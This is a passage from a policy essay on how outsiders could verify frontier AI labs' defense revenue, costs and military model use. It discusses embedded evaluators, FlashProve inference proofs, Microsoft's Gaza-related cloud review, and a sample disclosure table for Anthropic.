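The telephone companies' outside accountants missed large errors, and a lab's auditor could too. The lab would also choose and pay that auditor. Publishing its rule for dividing shared costs between consumer and defense work would help, because outsiders could recalculate the result under a different rule.

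### Evaluators inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

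OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

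These evaluators study whether models are safe, and none of the announced projects covers military revenue or costs. Labs might also resist publishing such figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and dividing the cost of a training run between consumer and defense work would require that information.

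Their access could still help check the claims about data and military influence. OpenAI's assessors can see some of the code, training data and model versions that its own researchers use, according to company statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo also gets records of changes the company made during training. If their assignment were widened, the same people could look for Pentagon datasets or military tests in those records.

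Under the terms, Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable.

METR has already corrected the impression left by one of Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the statement was less certain, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public received that conclusion without most of the evidence. An accountant with similar access could test a lab's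 claim that its defense work pays for itself, though readers would likewise have to trust the accountant.

### Proof of which model answered

A lab might say that the army and the public use the same model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that could help confirm this. The lab publishes a kind of fingerprint of a model's weights and can then attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint produced it. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), someone who checks the proof learns nothing else about the weights.

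An inspector with a security clearance could collect proofs from a classified system and compare them with the fingerprint of the public model. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. If the proofs matched, the inspector could announce, without revealing any question or answer, that the military was using the public weights.

An inspector would learn very little from finding that the military and public models have different fingerprints. Even a short round of extra training changes the weights, so the fingerprints could differ even if almost all of the military model's cost was spent on developing the public one. FlashProve proves which weights produced an answer, but not how the lab trained them, on what data or with whose money.

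The method also takes a lot of computing. In tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, producing a proof took 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Spot-checking one answer in every thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the total computing, provided the inspector chose the answers after the model had given them. Anthropic does not guarantee that the running code matches the design it verified mathematically, and it has no plans to deploy the system, according to Sacra.

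### What a supplier can see

Some labs might say they can't report on military use because they don't know what the military does with their products. Microsoft's experience in 2025 suggests this is partly true.

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that Israel's military used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. In August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft opened a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, said this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and Microsoft cut off the Israeli defense ministry's access to some services.

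For its second review, Microsoft relied on its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and did not open the ministry's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services, but it took journalists to reveal what the storage was for.

AI companies also may not know how the military uses their models. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive whether its models had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. But a company that bills for usage has to measure it, so a lab can still know what a military user paid and roughly what the service cost. Not knowing what the military did is therefore a poor reason not to publish revenue from that line of business.

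### What a lab could publish without revealing operations

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out parts of the labs' contracts, but neither reason requires a company to hide every total.

The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, but not a breakdown by operation. In fiscal 2024 it spent $76.5 billion on national intelligence and $29.8 billion on military intelligence. SpaceX, which builds secret satellites, publishes the federal government's share of its revenue.

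A lab could publish, once a year and after a delay of several months, its total revenue from all armed forces, the incremental cost of serving them, the number of full-time staff involved, and its rule for dividing shared costs. It should not publish monthly usage on classified networks, because a sudden rise might reveal that an operation was coming. Usage by individual military commands, the location of classified machines, and the abilities of special military models could also help an adversary.

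If a lab's defense business is small and has one large classified contract, publishing annual defense revenue would reveal the contract's price. The lab could instead publish a range, such as $50 million to $250 million. Readers could still see that defense made up at most 0.5% of total revenue of $50 billion.

Commercial secrecy is a better objection to publishing costs, because competitors could use a lab's profit margin to underbid it. Publishing a three-year average would reveal less. The lab could also ask its auditor to confirm only that the defense line's revenue covered its incremental cost. That would answer the main question about subsidy without disclosing any dollar figures, though readers would have to trust the auditor's judgment about which costs to count.

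### A one-page disclosure form

Stanford's transparency report scores a developer's published documents on a numbered list of questions, which makes gaps easy to spot. A form on defense work could do the same. The version below covers Anthropic for January to September 2026, because its prospectus gives more financial detail than OpenAI has published. The financial figures come from Sacra's summary of that prospectus.

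| Question | Anthropic's answer, as far as public facts allow |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.2 billion, 79% from usage and 21% from subscriptions |
| Large customers | None above 10% of revenue; the top five provided about 25% |
| Revenue from armed forces | Not published; direct sales to the whole US government were at most $3.3 billion |
| Military sales through contractors and cloud providers | Not published |
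| Incremental cost of the defense line | Not published |
| Main shared costs | $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers |
| Transfer price, or rule for dividing shared costs | Not published |
| Operating result | Loss of $1.26 billion, which investors bore |
| Models for military use | Claude Gov; the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models in March |
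| Military data in public models | Not published; the 2025 agreement let the Pentagon share test datasets |
| Consumer data in military models | Some Claude models trained on data from users who opted in; any link to Claude Gov is unpublished |
| Staff who work on both lines | Number not published; the 2025 agreement called for engineers and policy experts to take part in Pentagon exercises |
| Separate accounts for defense work | Not published |
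| Outside checks | Financial auditors for the whole company and METR for safety risks; no published check of the defense line |
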